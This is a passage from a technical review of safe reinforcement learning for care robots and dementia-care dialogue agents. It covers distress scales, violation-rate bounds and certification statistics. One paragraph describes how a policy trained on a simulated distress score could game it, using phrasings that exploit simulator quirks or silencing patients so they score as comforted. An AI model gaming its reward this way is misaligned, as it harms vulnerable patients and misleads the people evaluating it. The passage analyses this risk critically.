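| Qwen3.5-9B, no special training | none | 0.47 | 0.60 | 22.4% |
| Imitation of example dialogues | none | 0.57 | 0.67 | 14.1% |
| PPO | penalty of 5 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 12.3% |
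| GRPO | penalty of 5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | one of five scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | no veto | 0.82 | 0.83 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | veto | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2.1% |

GDPO is an earlier variant of GRPO that standardises each score separately but gives all turns of a conversation the same advantage.

All three reinforcement learning baselines penalize safety violations, but their penalties are easier to outweigh. In PPO and GRPO, a conversation can earn 20 points from the judge, while a violation subtracts 5. The last two rows differ only in the veto, which cut violations by about two thirds and left both quality scores unchanged. When added to GDPO alone, the veto cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8% but lowered care quality from 0.74 to 0.72, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more cautious policy.

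The claim that T²-GRPO wins on every measure is slightly too strong, since GPT-5.4 has higher dialogue quality. A more serious problem is that the table gives no success rate for the care task. The paper describes one part of the care-quality score as a measure of progress towards the task, but the published questions for that part cover politeness, putting the patient at ease, listening, trustworthiness and confidence in the care. None of the 17 questions behind the score covers whether the patient took the pill or ate the meal.

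The violation rate also depends on who sets the flag. In a separate check, the training judge and a model from a third company each flagged 2,000 conversations by the finished policy. They disagreed on 47 of them, mostly over whether the caregiver had been firm or coercive. Song and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

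The observed disagreement is 47 / 2,000 = 2.35%, so a kappa of 0.87 implies a chance disagreement of about 18%. Two judges who each flag a share p of conversations disagree by chance in 2p(1 − p) of cases, so p is about 10%, nearly five times the 2.1% in the main results. If each judge had flagged only 2.1%, 47 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.43. Either these judges are much stricter than Claude Opus 4.7, or one of the published figures is wrong.

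Ten people, six of them caregivers, also compared pairs of written conversations for quality of care and preferred T²-GRPO to the baselines. The paper reports no comparison of the safety flag with human judgements, apart from a manual review of the 47 disputed cases.

### A robot that helps with shopping

Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) simulated a much simpler patient in an earlier paper, *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*. They trained a simulated robot to help a person with mild or moderate dementia through a shopping exercise. At any moment, the person's forgetfulness, confusion, anger and disengagement are each either present or absent, which gives 16 possible states.

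The robot can do nothing, encourage the person, give a hint or give an instruction. A table of probabilities determines what happens next. For example, an instruction leaves a forgetful person forgetful in 5% of cases. The researchers chose these probabilities themselves, guided by qualitative observations from earlier studies.

The reward function penalizes distress. At each step, it subtracts 5 points if the person is angry and 1 point for each of the other conditions. Completing a subtask, such as finding one item on the list, earns 50 points. The function also subtracts up to 5 points for help, so that the robot leaves the person as much independence as possible.

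The trained robot earned an average return of about 140, compared with about 70 for a robot that chose actions at random. The return does not show how much of the gain came from finished subtasks and how much from less anger.

The robot also learned to encourage the person whenever they were angry. The model's table of probabilities made this almost inevitable, because a subtask counts as complete only when all four conditions are absent, anger never passes by itself, and encouragement is the only one of the four actions that ends it. Since the simulated person cannot complete a subtask while angry, the model also cannot represent a robot that gets the task done but upsets the person.

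GPT-4o, a language model, turned the states into descriptions of behaviour and the robot's actions into sentences. The researchers found the exchanges reasonable but had no outside experts assess them, and they acknowledge that a higher return may not mean better care. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) describes a later simulator. Fourteen dementia-care specialists rated 112 turns by its simulated patients and generally found them moderately to highly plausible.

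### Causal knowledge in memory therapy

*Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates reminiscence therapy, in which a robot prompts a patient to talk about their memories. The patient's state combines their last reply (none, irrelevant or relevant), mood (negative, neutral or positive) and confusion (yes or no), for 18 states in total. The robot can ask an easy, moderate or difficult question, repeat itself, explain or comfort. If negative mood or confusion persists, a fixed rule overrides the policy and the robot offers the patient a choice.

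The researchers first recorded simulated sessions in which the robot acted at random. From these they inferred a graph of causes and effects and estimated how much each action changes the reward in each state. For a confused person in a neutral mood who has just given an irrelevant reply, explaining yields 4.3 points more reward than asking an easy question. Comforting someone who is already happy and not confused lowers the reward by more than 6 points. During training, the agent sometimes followed the graph and sometimes its own estimates.

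The guidance sped up early learning, but an agent trained without it eventually reached similar returns. When the guided agents kept following the graph in testing, the unguided agent did better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that causal guidance is useful for training and should fade out before use. Two nurse practitioners who specialise in dementia judged the graph consistent with clinical knowledge. The graph came from simulated sessions, so their approval is better evidence about the simulator's assumptions than about patients.

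Mood and confusion are again part of the reward, and the paper does not report distress separately. The robot loses 3 points for a negative mood, but it gains 3 for a relevant answer to a difficult question and 2 if the person is not confused. It therefore still gains 2 points overall each time someone who is upset but not confused gives a relevant answer to a difficult question. It loses 200 points if the session ends early, which gives it a strong incentive to keep the person talking.

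### A proposed limit on emotional harm

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose to treat emotional safety as a constraint. They have in mind apps that support people with mental illness or addiction, not dementia care. The problem is a CMDP with discounting:

maximise E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)]

subject to E[Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

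The state s_t includes an estimate of the user's emotions, based, for example, on their words or tone of voice. R rewards engagement, and C counts emotionally or ethically inappropriate recommendations. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit d, as in Safety Gym.

Emotional harm also appears in the reward, which is a weighted sum of engagement and emotional fit minus a penalty for safety violations, so the agent is penalized twice for the same violation. The published update for the multiplier λ leaves out the rule that keeps it from falling below zero. If the agent stayed under the limit for long enough, λ would become negative and the agent would earn reward for upsetting people.

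Keerthana and Gupta refer to hard safety limits, but their method limits only expected cost. The paper outlines a simulation and several baselines for testing the proposal, including an agent trained on engagement alone, but reports no results.

### More pills taken, more distress

In this invented example, the best policy depends on whether the designer penalizes distress in the reward or sets a limit on it. Three policies are designed to get patients to take a pill, and each pill taken earns 10 points. The cost is the number of turns per conversation in which the patient is severely distressed. The designer either subtracts this cost from the reward with some weight or limits it to 0.5.

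| Policy | Pill taken | Distressed turns per conversation | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 10 | Limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the pill again later | 60% | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | kept |
| Repeats the request calmly | 75% | 0.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | kept |
| Insists | 90% | 1.5 | 7.5 | −6.0 | broken |

With a weight of 1, the insistent policy scores highest. It leads to 50% more pills being taken than the first policy, but causes more than seven times as much distress. With a weight of 10, offering the pill later scores highest. Under the limit, the best permitted policy is to repeat the request. Any weight between 1.5 and 5 would also select that policy, but to choose such a weight the designer would have to know the range before training.

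A weight of 1 means that one pill is worth ten turns of severe distress, and few designers would knowingly choose that trade-off. Setting a limit instead means deciding how much distress is acceptable for the sake of the medicine, which a doctor or relative may find easier. The limit should depend on the pill, because missing a vitamin tablet matters little but missing a heart drug may be worse than a few minutes of crying.

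### Measuring distress in people with dementia

Participants in the dressing studies rated their own comfort. Many people with advanced dementia cannot do that, so carers and researchers rely on scales that an observer fills in.

Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) is a common choice for measuring pain. According to *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6)*, the observer scores five items from 0 to 2, including breathing, negative vocalisation, facial expression and body language, for a maximum of 10. *Pain in elderly people with severe dementia* reports that PAINAD's developers tested it on only 19 patients.

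Researchers check such scales by having two observers rate the same person. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a review that covers 12 studies of PAINAD, found agreement between raters of 0.79 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Agreement can be much lower when there is little behavior to observe. *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia* cites one study in which agreement was 0.80 while patients were moving and 0.24 while they were at rest.

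Agreement between raters doesn't show that a scale is accurate, and a scale that is accurate on average may still be too coarse to register a change. The review of the 12 studies rated the overall evidence for PAINAD as limited, and the evidence that it detects change as inadequate. These ratings matter for T²-GRPO because its distress score borrows many of its signs from PAINAD and its turn reward consists entirely of changes in that score. *Invariance of the PAINAD Scale Between the Black and White Residents* notes that residents too agitated by pain to agree to take part may be missing from its sample, so the research may also leave out the people in most distress.

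Agitation scales usually cover a longer period. *Evaluating the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of Dementia Care Mapping™* describes the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, in which staff report how often a resident showed each of 29 behaviours, such as pacing, over the previous two weeks. *The Effects of Hand Massage on Stress and Agitation* reports agreement between raters of 0.82 to 0.92 for the inventory and also used it for ten-minute observations. An expert definition quoted in *A Confirmatory and an Exploratory Factor Analysis of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory* requires the behaviour to last at least two weeks, so a ten-turn conversation is too short to diagnose agitation under that definition.

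In *A randomized, controlled cross-over trial of dermally-applied lavender (Lavandula angustifolia) oil*, a research assistant recorded, minute by minute, whether a chosen agitated behaviour occurred and which emotion predominated. Agreement between observers averaged a kappa of 0.98 for the behaviour, measured in training sessions, and 0.92 for the emotion. A trial of a care robot could use the same method to compare two policies.

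### Why a simulated score is not yet a measure

Song and colleagues checked their distress score against human judgement. Three people with caregiving or clinical experience rated 300 turns by simulated patients, and their majority rating matched the automatic score exactly in 78.6% of cases for distress and 81.2% for resistance. But the raters applied the same definitions as the program, to behaviour generated by DemMA. Their agreement shows that the program applies its rules much as people would, but not that a real patient would have cried at that point or that the rules identify distress. Several of the moderate signs, such as repeating words or staring blankly, are also common symptoms of dementia in people who are not upset.

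Conversations in which simulated distress fell also tended to receive better ratings from the model judge and from people (correlations of 0.62 and 0.58). All of these ratings are based on the same written conversations, so if DemMA makes simulated patients calm down too easily, the score, the judge and the human readers will all be too favourable, and only observing real patients could reveal the error.

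A nurse who fills in an observer scale such as PAINAD has no reason to lower the score except by relieving the pain. But a policy trained on a distress score will use any wording that lowers it, including wording that exploits a quirk of the simulator. For example, it might learn that a certain phrase makes DemMA write "smiling", which cancels a sigh in the score, or that some patients go quiet when a caregiver talks over them. Several seconds of silence add nothing to the distress score and count only as hesitation on the resistance score, so a patient who has given up protesting can score like one who has been comforted.

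## How many test episodes show that a limit is kept

Even if a cost measures the right thing, a test shows only a sample of the policy's behavior. Suppose researchers run a trained, fixed policy for n episodes and count the violations, the episodes in which it breaks a stated requirement. They want to know the true violation rate p, the share of episodes that would be violations if they ran endlessly many of the same kind.

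How small p has to be depends on how often the robot acts. At a rate of 1% per spoonful, someone who eats 90 spoonfuls a day would suffer a hard contact almost daily. At 0.1%, it would happen about every 11 days.

### When every test episode is clean

If the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in n of them is

(1 − p)^n

A policy that violates the limit in 5% of episodes would complete 100 episodes without a violation only 0.6% of the time. A policy with a 1% violation rate would do so 37% of the time. A hundred episodes without a violation are therefore good evidence against a rate of 5% but almost no evidence against a rate of 1%.

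To get a bound, researchers first choose how unlikely a result must be before they rule out the rate that would produce it. The usual choice is 5%. They then solve for the rate at which a clean test has exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean episodes this gives 1 − 0.05^0.01 = 0.0295, so the true rate may still be about 3%. The same equation solved for n gives the number of clean episodes that a limit requires:

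n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick approximation is 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. A limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many episodes.

The result is a 95% upper bound. As with a confidence interval, the 95% refers to how often the method gives a correct bound over repeated tests, not to the probability that a particular policy keeps its limit.

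A policy that keeps the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. A sensible test therefore uses more episodes and allows a few violations.

### When there are some violations

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of violations. Suppose a policy has 2 violations in 100 episodes. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which 2 or fewer violations would have a probability of 2.5%:

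(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 + 4,950p²(1 − p)^98 = 0.025

The solution is p = 7.0%, which is the upper end of the range. The lower end is 0.24%, the rate at which the probability of 2 *or more* violations is 2.5%. So although the observed rate is 2%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.0%.

The interval allows a 2.5% error at each end. A researcher who only needs an upper bound can allow the full 5% error at that end, which lowers the bound from 7.0% to 6.2%. When there are no violations, this one-sided bound is the same as the one given by the formula for clean episodes.

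A common approximation, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.7% to 4.7% here. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end would wrongly suggest that the policy had met a 5% limit. With no violations, the interval has zero width. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, reject such approximations for safety tests because they are least reliable when the rate is close to 0 or 1.

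They also calculate how many episodes a policy needs to show a rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, depending on how many violations occur:

| Violations observed | Episodes needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

A policy whose true rate is just below the limit needs a very long test to show that it keeps the limit, and one whose rate is above the limit will usually fail however long the test is.

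### Kept, broken or undecided

A test can end in three ways. If the whole interval lies below the limit, the policy has been shown to keep it. If the whole interval lies above, the policy has been shown to break it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the test has not settled the matter. For a limit of 5% and 100 episodes:

| Violations | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% | kept |
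| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | undecided |
| 12 | 6.4% to 20.0% | broken |

More episodes can settle the second case. If the policy had 8 violations in 400 episodes, the observed rate would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to between 0.9% and 3.9%.

An observed rate below a limit does not always show that the limit is kept. In the object-picking study by Mulkana and colleagues, the final policy exceeded 50 newtons once in 1,000 simulated episodes, and the CPO policy did so seven times. Both rates are below 1%, but the confidence intervals extend to about 0.6% and 1.4%, so only the final policy has been shown to stay below a 1% limit.

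### Why an average below the limit is not enough

Many papers on constrained training report an average cost and call the policy safe if the average is below the limit d. That average is only an estimate of the expected cost, so if the expected cost is slightly above d, close to half of all tests may still produce an average below d.

Rare severe costs make it harder to tell from a test whether a limit is kept. Suppose a feeding robot's force limit is 10 newtons, and the cost of an episode is the amount by which its peak force exceeds that. The robot exceeds the limit by 40 newtons in an average of one episode in 200 and stays within it in the rest. Its expected cost is 40 / 200 = 0.2 newtons, twice an expected-cost limit of 0.1 newtons. But 61% of 100-episode tests contain no such episode (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), so their average cost is zero. A test with exactly one has an average cost of 0.4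 newtons.

Nothing in the clean tests reveals the missing episodes, so a valid bound has to allow for the largest cost that could occur. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

expected cost ≤ average cost + B × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where B is the largest possible cost and δ is the permitted chance of error. If the excess force can't be more than 50 newtons and δ is 0.05, then 100 episodes add a margin of 6.1 newtons. To reduce the margin to 0.1 newtons would take about 374,000 episodes.

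When violations are rare, counting them is more efficient. The expected excess is at most 50 newtons times the probability of any excess. After 1,497 episodes without a violation, that probability is below 0.2%, so the expected excess is below 0.1 newtons.

### CORE-RL: accepting a policy without seeing inside it

GS and colleagues designed their procedure for buyers who can send observations to a policy and receive its actions, but can't examine its neural network or training. Their main example is equipment for mobile phone networks.

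An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or the episode's total cost exceeds a budget d. Because missing the goal is a failure, a policy can't pass by standing still or ending its episodes early. The policy passes if an upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

They trained one policy with each of four algorithms in three Safety-Gymnasium environments. In one, a four-legged robot called Ant has to keep to a speed limit. In the other two, robots called Point and Car have to reach a goal. They tested each policy for 10,000 episodes at every noise setting, drawing a new starting state and new noise for each episode so that the episodes would be independent.

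The table gives the observed failure rates without noise, with the upper bounds in brackets, for a budget of 100.

| Algorithm | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% (99.3%) | 19.5% (20.4%) | 10.6% (11.3%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.9% (81.8%) | 13.7% (14.5%) | 7.8% (8.4%) |
| TRPO | 99.9% (99.9%) | 19.7% (20.6%) | 12.3% (13.1%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% (1.0%) | 4.6% (5.1%) | 2.9% (3.3%) |

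Only TRPO-Lagrangian passes, and it does so on Ant and Point. Its Car policy failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes (4.6%), which is below the 5% threshold, but the upper bound on its failure rate is just above 5%. GS and colleagues mark it "Fail", the same verdict they give PPO on Ant, which failed in 99% of episodes. Under the three verdicts, the Car policy is undecided. At the same failure rate, roughly 15,000 episodes would have been enough for it to pass.

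The upper bound on failure also depends heavily on the budget, which is the total cost a policy may incur in a test episode. The Lagrangian policies were trained with a cost limit of 25 but tested with a budget of 100. For the Point policy under small adversarial disturbances, the bound averaged 3.3% across nine settings with a budget of 100, and 47.5% with a budget of 25.

Hoeffding's inequality establishes little from the same data. The Point policy's average cost without noise was 29.3, with a margin of 15 even after 10,000 episodes, so the bound doesn't show whether the policy's expected cost is above or below the training limit of 25. For reward, the margin was 300, so an average of 21.7 guarantees only that the expected reward is at least −278.

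The policies' certificates did not always hold when the researchers added noise to the sensor readings, the actions or both, scaled to the range of each quantity. With noise of 0.1 on the actions, the Point policy's failure rate stayed at about 3%, but noise of 0.05 on the sensors raised it from 2.9% to 38.9%. The set of conditions in which a policy passes is its *operational design domain*, and for this policy the domain includes imprecise motors but not random sensor noise of that size. A feeding robot with a blurred view of the mouth could have the same weakness.

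Each certificate covers one finished policy, one budget and one noise setting. GS and colleagues trained with one random seed per algorithm and environment, so their results do not show how often TRPO-Lagrangian would produce a policy that passes. They left tests in real deployments to later work.

### Certified Safety Curation: data, averages and episodes

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) gives three different statistical guarantees for simulated robots. The robots' policies learn from recorded episodes, without further trial and error. A neural network first learns to tell which of two short clips is safer, then scores whole episodes. A new policy imitates the episodes that score well.

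The main guarantee concerns the recordings. Someone judges 200 of them, noting only whether each went over its cost budget. The method uses these judgements to look for a score threshold above which at most 25% of the recordings are unsafe, and it limits the chance of certifying a wrong threshold to 10%. It certifies a task only if it finds such a threshold, which it did for four of the 15 tasks.

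A policy trained on a certified set of recordings can still be unsafe. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, which was within the target, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even when policies were trained only on recordings known to be within budget, their average cost exceeded the budget in three of the 15 tasks.

Haroon and Fleming therefore also tested the finished policies, training five for each task and running each for 100 episodes. The average cost was within budget on 12 of 15 tasks. They then pooled the episodes and used the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the chance that an episode exceeds its budget. Across all tasks, the bound was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated every recording.

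To bound the *expected* cost, they needed a different method and far more episodes. Their bound takes the observed spread of costs into account, which usually makes it much tighter than Hoeffding's. It still includes a term for the largest possible cost,

7B × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With B = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this term alone is 71 after 100 episodes, well above the budgets of 20 and 25. After 2,000 episodes it is 3.5. So they ran each of the 75 policies for 2,000 new episodes, 150,000 in all.

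The table shows five of the tasks. The bound on expected cost is for the worst of the five policies, and the bound in the last column uses the pooled results of the original 100-episode tests. Both are 90% confidence bounds.

| Task | Budget | Average cost | Bound on expected cost | Bound on share of episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.5% |
| Point Goal 2 | 25 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 31.8% |
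| Car Button 2 | 25 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 24.8% |
| Point Circle 1 | 25 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 28.9% |
| Swimmer | 20 | 59.7 | 221.3 | 42.7% |

With 2,000 episodes instead of 100, the average was within budget on the same 12 tasks, so the 100-episode averages had sorted the tasks correctly. But the 2,000-episode bounds could confirm that the limit was kept for only ten of the 12. Car Button 2's bound was 1.1 over budget, although all five of its policies had averages within budget. The other unconfirmed task was Point Circle 1, where two of the five policies averaged 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three stayed between 4.7 and 7.3. The paper gives no lower bounds, so it doesn't formally show that the remaining three tasks break the limit.

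The policies for Point Goal 2 keep expected cost within the limit, with statistical backing, but about 29% of test episodes went over budget, which corresponds to the bound of 31.8%. Both results can hold because the limit applies only to the average. If the budget stood for the roughness a person can bear during a bath, these policies would meet the formal requirement and still be too rough in more than one bath out of four.

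### Bounds with a map of the safe states

A violation rate does not show which states lead to violations. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) combines bounds on the rate with a *barrier certificate*, a function that marks the states from which the policy is likely to remain safe.

They trained PPO for 100,000 episodes on two simulated tasks, Ant and CartPole (where a cart has to keep a pole upright). A second neural network compressed the camera images into a short list of numbers. The researchers then used 1,000 recorded episodes to draw two boundaries in this compressed space, one strict and one generous. The safety of states between the boundaries is uncertain. They trained for another 100,000 episodes from starting states that tend to lead to these uncertain states.

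The table gives the reported lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, with a permitted error of 0.1%.

| Stage | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 100,000 episodes | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| After ordinary further training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| After training on uncertain states | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

Targeted training narrowed the intervals and lowered their upper ends, but the final policies are still far from a standard suitable for care. The reported bounds show that both break a 5% limit.

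If the goal is only to bound the violation rate, a simple count gives a narrower interval. With 150 violations in 1,000 independent episodes, a Clopper–Pearson interval at the same confidence would be about 8 percentage points wide, compared with 30 for the first Ant result. The more elaborate method is worth using when a map of safe and uncertain states is also needed. The table's figures are averages over several seeds, so no pair of bounds is a guarantee for a particular policy. Prashant and Easwaran assume that the sampled episodes resemble those in deployment and that every starting state is safe. The second assumption would be hard to defend if the person being fed were already coughing when the spoon arrived.

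### Three hundred episodes with ten people

All the bounds so far assume that episodes are independent, or at least that each is drawn afresh from the situations in which the robot will work. Repeated tests with the same person usually break this assumption, because a policy that handles someone's arm well once will probably do so again.

The policy described earlier treats nine users in ten gently but hurts the tenth, who has a tremor, on every attempt. If a team tests it on ten people, 30 times each, there is a 35% chance that none of them has a tremor. The team would then record 300 clean episodes and report a violation rate below 1%, although the true rate across the population is 10%.

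Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for such groups:

effective number of episodes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of episodes per person and ρ is the correlation between two episodes with the same person. Mulkana and colleagues recorded 360 trials with 12 people, and no contact reached the limit of 50 newtons. The upper bound on the violation rate depends heavily on ρ:

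| Correlation within a person | Effective number of episodes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Researchers cannot estimate ρ from data with no violations, because every trial had the same result. It is therefore more cautious to count people rather than trials. To show that fewer than 1% of people experience a violation during a test session, researchers would need to test 299 people and observe no violations, but the largest dressing study described earlier had only 17 participants.

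Simulated tests can have the same problem. The 2,000 test conversations in the dementia-care study by Song and colleagues came from only 200 scenarios. Conversations about the same false belief are likely to go wrong together, so an interval that treats all 2,000 as independent would be too narrow.

Repeating episodes with one person is appropriate if the claim is only about that person. Even then, thirty spoonfuls at one lunch are weaker evidence than thirty spread over a month, which would include days when the person is tired or unwell.

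### Stopping early and choosing the winner

A team has to set the number of test episodes before testing starts. Suppose it needs 299 clean episodes and restarts the count after every violation, perhaps because it attributes each one to a hardware fault. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% will eventually pass, after about 1,900 episodes on average. The final 299 episodes would seem to show a rate below 1%, but the team could get the same result for almost any policy by testing long enough.

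If a team wants to check the results as they arrive, it can use a sequential test, which sets stricter thresholds to account for the repeated checks. If the team repairs the robot after a violation, the repaired robot is a new system and the team may start a new count, but it should also report the earlier count.

Choosing the best of several policies has a similar effect. Suppose a team trains ten policies, each with a true violation rate of 3%, and tests each for 100 episodes. Each policy has a 4.8% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 39%. The team would then report an upper bound just below 3% for a policy that is no better than the others. The simplest remedy is to choose the policy with one set of episodes and test it on another.

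Haroon and Fleming measured this kind of optimism in their certificates for recordings. For each task, they selected a set of 200 recordings 6,000 times. The method issued 3,891 certificates for Point Goal 1, of which 7% were wrong. It issued only 25 for Ant, and all were wrong because none of the available thresholds met the target. The stated guarantee still held, because it limits how often the method issues a wrong certificate across all attempts, including refusals. For a buyer who sees only the certificates, the error rate can be as high as 100%. It would therefore help the buyer to know how many policies the vendor tested and how many tests failed.

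### Several limits at once

A care robot may have separate limits for force, speed, spilled food and distress. If each claim that a limit is kept has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong claim across all four can reach 20%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of claims, and is valid even if the limits tend to fail together.

GS and colleagues divided an allowed error of 10% equally among their nine noise settings, which gave 10% / 9 ≈ 1.1% for each. To show a rate below 1% for each of nine limits with an overall error of 5%, a team needs 517 episodes without a violation, less than twice the 299 needed for a single limit. The team can use the same episodes for all nine limits.

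A developer who tests nine limits and advertises the ones that passed needs the correction, since each test is another chance of a lucky result. The correction is unnecessary if the developer accepts the policy only when all nine tests pass, because a policy that breaks any limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all nine.

Another option is to count an episode as a violation if it breaks any of the limits. A single bound then covers all of them. But this counts a spilled spoonful the same as an injury, so a policy could fail because of spills alone.

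### From simulated people to patients

A statistical bound applies only to the kind of episodes tested. If 2,995 simulated meals pass without a violation, the violation rate is probably below 0.1% for people simulated the same way, including their mouths and tremors. More simulated meals would tighten the bound but would not make the simulator more realistic. In CORE-RL, failures jumped under sensor noise, which is a much smaller change than replacing a simulated person with a real one.

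*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out six rungs from a learned policy to routine use. The review mostly covers treatment decisions, health apps and staff allocation, but its questions also suit a care robot. The last column of the table applies them to feeding.

| Rung | Question | For a feeding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the stated problem match the care? | Do users and carers agree that peak force is the right cost? |
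| Identification | Can existing data support the comparison? | Do the recordings include people who cough or jerk forward? |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | How does it compare with a simple scripted movement? |
| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible changes? | What happens with a tremor or a blurred camera image? |
| Prospective study | Does it help in actual use? | How do supervised meals with the intended users go? |
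| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Who checks for problems as the user's condition changes? |

Each rung depends on those below it and does not replace them. CORE-RL's certificates belong on the estimation and stress-testing rungs. Only a prospective study can show how a policy behaves when users react to it and carers intervene. Such a study measures the robot and the carer together, because a carer who moves the spoon away in time prevents a violation that the policy alone would have caused. Zhao asks researchers to record when people override a system and to name the highest rung they have reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation result for clinical validation.

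Zhao recommends a silent trial after simulation and before a controlled study. During the trial, the system makes recommendations that do not affect care. This is easy for a program that suggests drug doses. A feeding robot could observe a carer giving a meal and calculate what it would have done, but this would not measure the forces its own movements would have caused. Testing touch requires some real exposure, so researchers have to limit the harm with other measures, such as low motor strength and an emergency stop.

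The review also warns that limits on expected cost may be insufficient in clinical use if a rare violation is severe. It suggests adding safeguards on individual actions and giving clinicians the authority to intervene. The arithmetic supports this advice. If an injury is so serious that it can be tolerated at most once in 100,000 meals, showing by testing alone that a robot meets that limit would take about 300,000 independent meals without such an injury. No trial of a care robot will be that large before it goes into service, so the case for its safety has to rest partly on physical limits, such as a spoon that breaks away.

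Monitoring after launch can add the missing observations if the robot or the carers record violations. The count applies only to the version in use, so a software update that changes the policy resets it to zero unless the developer can show that the change does not affect safety.

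## Comparing constrained and unconstrained policies across training runs

Test episodes with one finished robot are enough to check whether that robot stays within its safety limit, but not to establish that constrained training makes robots safer, because that claim also covers policies that nobody has trained yet.

### A thousand episodes from one run

Suppose that each of two training methods has five equally likely outcomes. These are the true violation rates of the resulting policies:

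| Method | Violation rates of the possible policies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 10% | 4% |
| Unconstrained | 5%, 6%, 7%, 9%, 13% | 8% |

Constrained training halves the average violation rate. But if a team trains one policy with each method, there is a 16% chance that the constrained policy has the higher violation rate. For example, the constrained policy might have a rate of 10% and the unconstrained one 5%. After 1,000 test episodes with each, the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points in favour of the unconstrained policy. The interval is correct for these two policies, but a team that used it to compare the methods would wrongly conclude that unconstrained training leads to fewer violations on average.

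More episodes reduce only one of the two sources of error. If a team trains R policies and tests each for n episodes, the variance of the average violation rate is

(variance between runs) / R + (variance between episodes) / (R × n)

For the constrained method above, this gives the following standard errors:

| Test | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 1,000 episodes | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
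| 1 run, 100,000 episodes | 100,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10 runs, 100 episodes each | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

Collecting 100 times as many episodes from one training run barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 episodes over ten runs cuts it by nearly two thirds.

### Twelve policies for a simulated car

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, publish results for each training run. They trained one group of policies with PPO-Lagrangian and another with PPO-Lagrangian plus a reward signal from CLIP, so the study compares two constrained methods. CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a description in words. During training, it compared images of a simulated car with descriptions of safe and unsafe driving, and the policy earned extra reward for a good match.

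In one task, the car has to reach a goal in a room with eight puddles and a moving box. Each step in contact with a puddle or the box adds 1 to the episode's cost. The limit is 25 per episode, and an episode with a cost above 100 counts as a catastrophe. The researchers trained each method six times, using three seeds at each of two training lengths, and tested every policy for 200 episodes. The table gives the catastrophe rates.

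| Training steps | Seed | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 million | 123 | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 million | 456 | 16.0% | 15.5% |
| 2 million | 42 | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| 2 million | 123 | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 million | 456 | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Average | | 13.2% | 12.7% |

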